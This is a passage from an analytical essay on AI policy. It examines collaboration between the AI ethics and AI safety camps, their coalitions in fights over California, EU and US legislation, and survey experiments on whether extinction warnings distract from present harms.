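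The separation is real, but 83.1% probably makes it look too sharp. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of these repeat authors as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. They also reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. If there were only two groups, those percentages would mean about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between them:

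(2.8 + 2.1) ÷ (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

The match suggests that the overall figure either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a camp.

Roytburg and Miller concluded that contact between ethics and safety researchers depends on a few brokers, because 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the share was still 52.9% when they shuffled the camp labels at random, so much of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect other authors regardless of subject.

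The study also has limited bearing on legislation. It shows that many researchers in the two fields do not work together, but their organizations might still sign the same letter, since signing may take an afternoon and writing a paper together takes months. The study may also miss civil-rights lawyers who lobby on AI but do not publish at machine-learning conferences.

### A common opponent

The preemption fight is the strongest evidence that a common opponent brought the two camps together, because a single letter could defend laws that mattered to both. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI fit this explanation fairly well too. On September 27, 2022, ten industry associations led by the software trade group BSA (2022) urged the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. Four weeks later, ten nonprofits asked the EU to include it. Their letter doesn't mention the industry statement,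 so the timing only suggests that they were responding to it.

Ethics and safety groups cooperated least in California in 2024. Many of the same trade associations opposed both SB 1047 and AB 2930, but the nonprofits mostly stuck to their own bills. To support both, a nonprofit would have had to learn a second subject, and the defeat of one bill did not directly hurt the other's supporters.

Studies of US lobbying coalitions also find industry and its allies on one side. *Game changer*, an analysis of congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023, distinguishes pro-technology groups, which stressed innovation, from pro-rights groups, which stressed human rights and safety. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* describes two coalitions during the Biden administration, one for minimal regulation and one for stricter controls. The California opposition lists fit this pattern well.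 But groups can make similar arguments without coordinating, so sorting them by their arguments doesn't show whether they worked together or took the same position independently.

Nonprofits seem to have at least as much evidence to offer as industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments sent to US federal agencies in 40 AI proceedings. It found that civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did in comments of the same length. The paper grouped all civil society organizations together, so the result cannot show whether ethics and safety groups cite the same research. It also did not study whether the evidence led any agency or legislature to change a rule.

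Of the five explanations, a common opponent best fits the cases where a single piece of legislation threatens or protects something each camp already values. But eleven fights are too few to distinguish among the five explanations, especially because several conditions often changed at once, as they did between SB 1047 and SB 53.

### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

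Some ethics advocates also avoid allying with safety groups because they fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

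Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated the likelihood and impact of those outcomes.

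The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

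One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi were right to put little weight on the second experiment's result.

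The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a frightened reader stops caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about politics, because the main results come from separate ratings. A participant can give two risks high scores without choosing between them, while a committee has to divide limited hearing time among bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes much the same distinction and says the finding leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

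Another experiment suggests that safety advocates have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work in advocacy and communications, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Messages about nearby problems such as jobs and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did. This might explain why the campaign for SB 53 talked so much about social media and children. It could also make the camps compete for the same stories while still wanting different laws.

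### The contest for legislators' time

The best argument that the ethics and safety agendas compete starts from legislators' limited time. The ACLU (2026) analyzed 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced in Congress and the states between 2023 and mid-April 2025. Legislators could examine only a fraction of them closely. Even the Senate subcommittee that took the most visible interest in AI in those years held just six hearings in its series on AI oversight during 2023 and 2024. Three were about rules in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which studied the series for signs of industry influence. The announced subjects did not include hiring, housing or policing, though they did not include extinction either.

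Legislators may also feel that one AI law is enough for the year. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and then vetoed SB 7, on automated firing, and New York and Illinois adopted frontier laws while Colorado was giving up most of its discrimination law. If frontier laws meet less resistance from business, politicians who want credit for regulating AI have reason to choose them over broader laws. The safety camp would benefit even if it had not sought that result. The same could happen in Congress if a federal deal covered only frontier models and ended interest in a broader law.

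The evidence from individual bills better supports the view that safety bills did not keep other AI bills from passing. California's discrimination bills were failing before SB 1047 was introduced. Colorado enacted its discrimination law in May 2024, the same month California's Senate passed SB 1047. California's legislature passed more AI bills in 2026, after SB 53, including bills on automated firing and on chatbots for children.

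California also passed SB 813, which lets the state approve organizations that evaluate AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Safety and ethics groups could both benefit from qualified auditors without either giving anything up. A safety group might want them to examine a frontier developer's tests, and an ethics group might want them to examine hiring software.

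*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and argues that people should normally assume that claims that one AI concern distracts from another are false. It relies on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which do not justify so strong an assumption about legislatures. Concern about one danger may well lead voters to worry about another, but committee chairs have limited hearing time and must still choose between bills.

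A more direct test would compare how often discrimination bills got hearings and votes in each state before and after a frontier bill appeared there, using similar states without one as controls. Researchers could start with the ACLU's collection, but it ends before New York passed the RAISE Act and before SB 53 became a frontier bill, so they would have to extend it through at least 2026. They would also have to account for the possibility that the same surge of interest in AI produced both kinds of bill.
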